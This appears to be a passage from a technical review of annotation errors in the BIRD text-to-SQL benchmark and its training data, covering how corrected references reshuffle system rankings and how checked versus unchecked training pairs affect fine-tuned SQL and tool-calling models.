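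Some of the errors are clear. One question is about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query selects those with more than 10. Another query sorts products by `UnitsInStock`, a column name that the human annotator invented. Other errors are more a matter of taste. When several films tie for the most ratings, Zhu, Choi and colleagues count a query that returns only one of them as wrong, while Li, Pourreza and colleagues treat this as a convention that may vary between organisations, so the 61% would be lower under looser rules.

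Running the queries would catch the missing column but not the wrong number of likes, and *SemanticAgent* (2026) reports the same weakness in checks on synthetic SQL pairs. Comparing each query's result with the reference result is a better check, but it also misses some errors. Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained a model by rewarding queries that returned the right result. About a third of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference query, according to a program that tests equivalence. One averaged the prices of a customer's individual items instead of whole orders, and it returned the right result only because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

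A language model is a limited substitute for an expert. The team's automatic reviewer, built on OpenAI's o3, was right 90.6% of the time when it reported an error, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. If those rates apply to whole pairs, filtering with this reviewer alone would have reduced the share of faulty pairs from 61% to about 55%. Experts also make mistakes. In a second expert's review, 16% of their first corrections failed.

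Correcting the test questions changed which systems looked best. After Wretblad and colleagues fixed the banking queries, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt overtook two elaborate prompting systems built on the same model. *Pervasive Annotation Errors* corrected 48 of 100 development examples and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh.

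The small sample is unlikely to be the main reason the ranking changed, although a few points' difference on 100 questions can easily be chance. Before the corrections, the ranking on these 100 questions closely matched the ranking on all 1,534 (a correlation of 0.85), but afterwards the match was weak (0.32). Some corrections clarified ambiguous questions, which may have helped some systems more than others.

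Several corrected versions of the benchmark now exist. The BIRD team released its own in November 2025, according to *Memo-SQL* (2026). *MCI-SQL* (2026) introduces another, with 412 corrected examples, and *NL2SQLBench* (2026) lists wrong queries that earlier audits had missed. Two papers that both report "accuracy on BIRD" may therefore have used different reference answers.

### When training and test data share an error

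An error in the test data is more misleading if the training data contains it too. Suppose 10 of 100 reference queries in the test data count duplicates when they shouldn't. A model that has learned this mistake will match those ten references, unlike a model that counts correctly. If the two do equally well on the other 90, the first scores ten points higher, but it would score ten points lower with corrected references.

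BIRD's annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, on two of the questions that were later corrected. CHESS had included the keyword and gained from the correction. CodeS, a fine-tuned model, had left it out, as the annotators had, and lost both points. Its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

Two questions are too few to prove that CodeS learned the mistake from its training data, but there is better evidence from another model. A model that Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained on BIRD's original pairs used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it. On two corrected tests, training on the original pairs lowered the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a large open model, by 7 and 5 points. Training on about a quarter as many verified pairs raised it by the same amounts. The original tests would have hidden some of the drop in accuracy because they scored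 the same mistakes as correct.

That comparison used different amounts of data, but Zhu and Kang kept the amount equal. They took 600 BIRD training pairs, corrected 372 of them, and trained five large models on both the original and corrected sets. On a corrected test, the models trained on the original pairs were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected pairs.

Both studies used reinforcement learning, where a wrong reference query can deny the model a reward for writing a correct one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the wrong query, so the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller than in these studies.

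### Checked and unchecked pairs at equal size

Few experiments have tested supervised fine-tuning on structured output while keeping the number of training pairs equal. In the most direct recent one, Li, Pourreza and colleagues had language models review 6,980 BIRD training pairs and removed the 19% that were wrong or conflicted with other pairs. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 46.5% accuracy, on three sets of about 5,650 pairs.

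| Training set | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 52.9% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Random sample | 49.0% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| All rejected pairs kept, some good ones removed | 49.7% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

At best, training on the random pairs raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and training on the cleaned pairs raised it by 7.8. The random pairs, which were unchecked, therefore gave about three quarters of the gain, and cleaning added the other 2 points. The researchers trained only one model on each set, and repeated runs can differ by about 1.3 points, so the size of the advantage from cleaning is uncertain.

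This experiment probably understates what thorough checking could achieve, because the cleaned set still contained many errors. Experts had separately examined 1,821 of the same questions and corrected the query in 45.6% of them. The filter removed 343 of these pairs, including 317 that the experts had corrected, so about 35% of the remaining pairs still had a query that the experts considered wrong. The test questions also still contained errors, which may have favoured the models trained on uncleaned data.

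An older experiment on tool calls found a larger effect. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used ToolBench, a large set of requests and calls that ChatGPT wrote for real web services. The researchers had ChatGPT check whether each request was specific, coherent and possible to fulfil, and whether the calls were complete, had the right arguments and included nothing unnecessary. Only 16% of the pairs passed every check. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on different selections of the pairs and measured how many of 420 test requests it handled adequately.

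| Training pairs | Number | Requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 35% |
| Requests checked | 10,000 | 49% |
| Requests and calls checked | 10,000 | 52% |
| Unchecked | 73,000 | 45% |

Fine-tuning on checked pairs worked better than fine-tuning on seven times as many unchecked pairs. Most of the gain came from removing bad requests, and the further gain from checking the calls is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two checks overlap, since an impossible request can't have a correct call, but a team that checks only the calls could still miss much of the benefit. The researchers had also repaired or discarded test requests by the same standards, so the checked pairs resembled the test more closely than the unchecked pairs did.

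The effect of checking depends on how bad the raw data is. On ToolAlpaca, a cleaner dataset in which automatic checks found errors in 45% of pairs, a model trained on checked pairs scored 54%, and one trained on a random sample scored 48%. The test had only 100 requests, so that difference could be due to chance. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) reports that filtering synthetic SQL pairs improved a very small model by only 0.9% compared with training on all of them.

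### Correct pairs that disagree

Training pairs can also conflict even when each one is defensible. If two analysts are asked how many accounts a bank has, one might count records and the other distinct account numbers. Either query may pass review, but training on both teaches the model two ways to answer the same question.

Li, Pourreza and colleagues tested this with prompts. They collected 120 BIRD questions on which such conventions change the result, and gave Gemini 3.8 Flash about 17 examples with each question. Without examples, the model got 58.3% right. Examples that followed the same convention as the reference query raised accuracy to 66.7%, examples that followed the opposite convention lowered it to 53.3%, and a mixture gave 60.8%.

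In a larger test with retrieved examples, accuracy was 75.2% when the collection was consistent and 58.1% when half of it followed the opposite convention, almost the same as with no examples (57.3%). The researchers didn't isolate the effect of conflicting conventions in fine-tuning. Whether a team uses its pairs for retrieval or fine-tuning, it will find these conflicts only if it compares the pairs with each other instead of just checking them one at a time.
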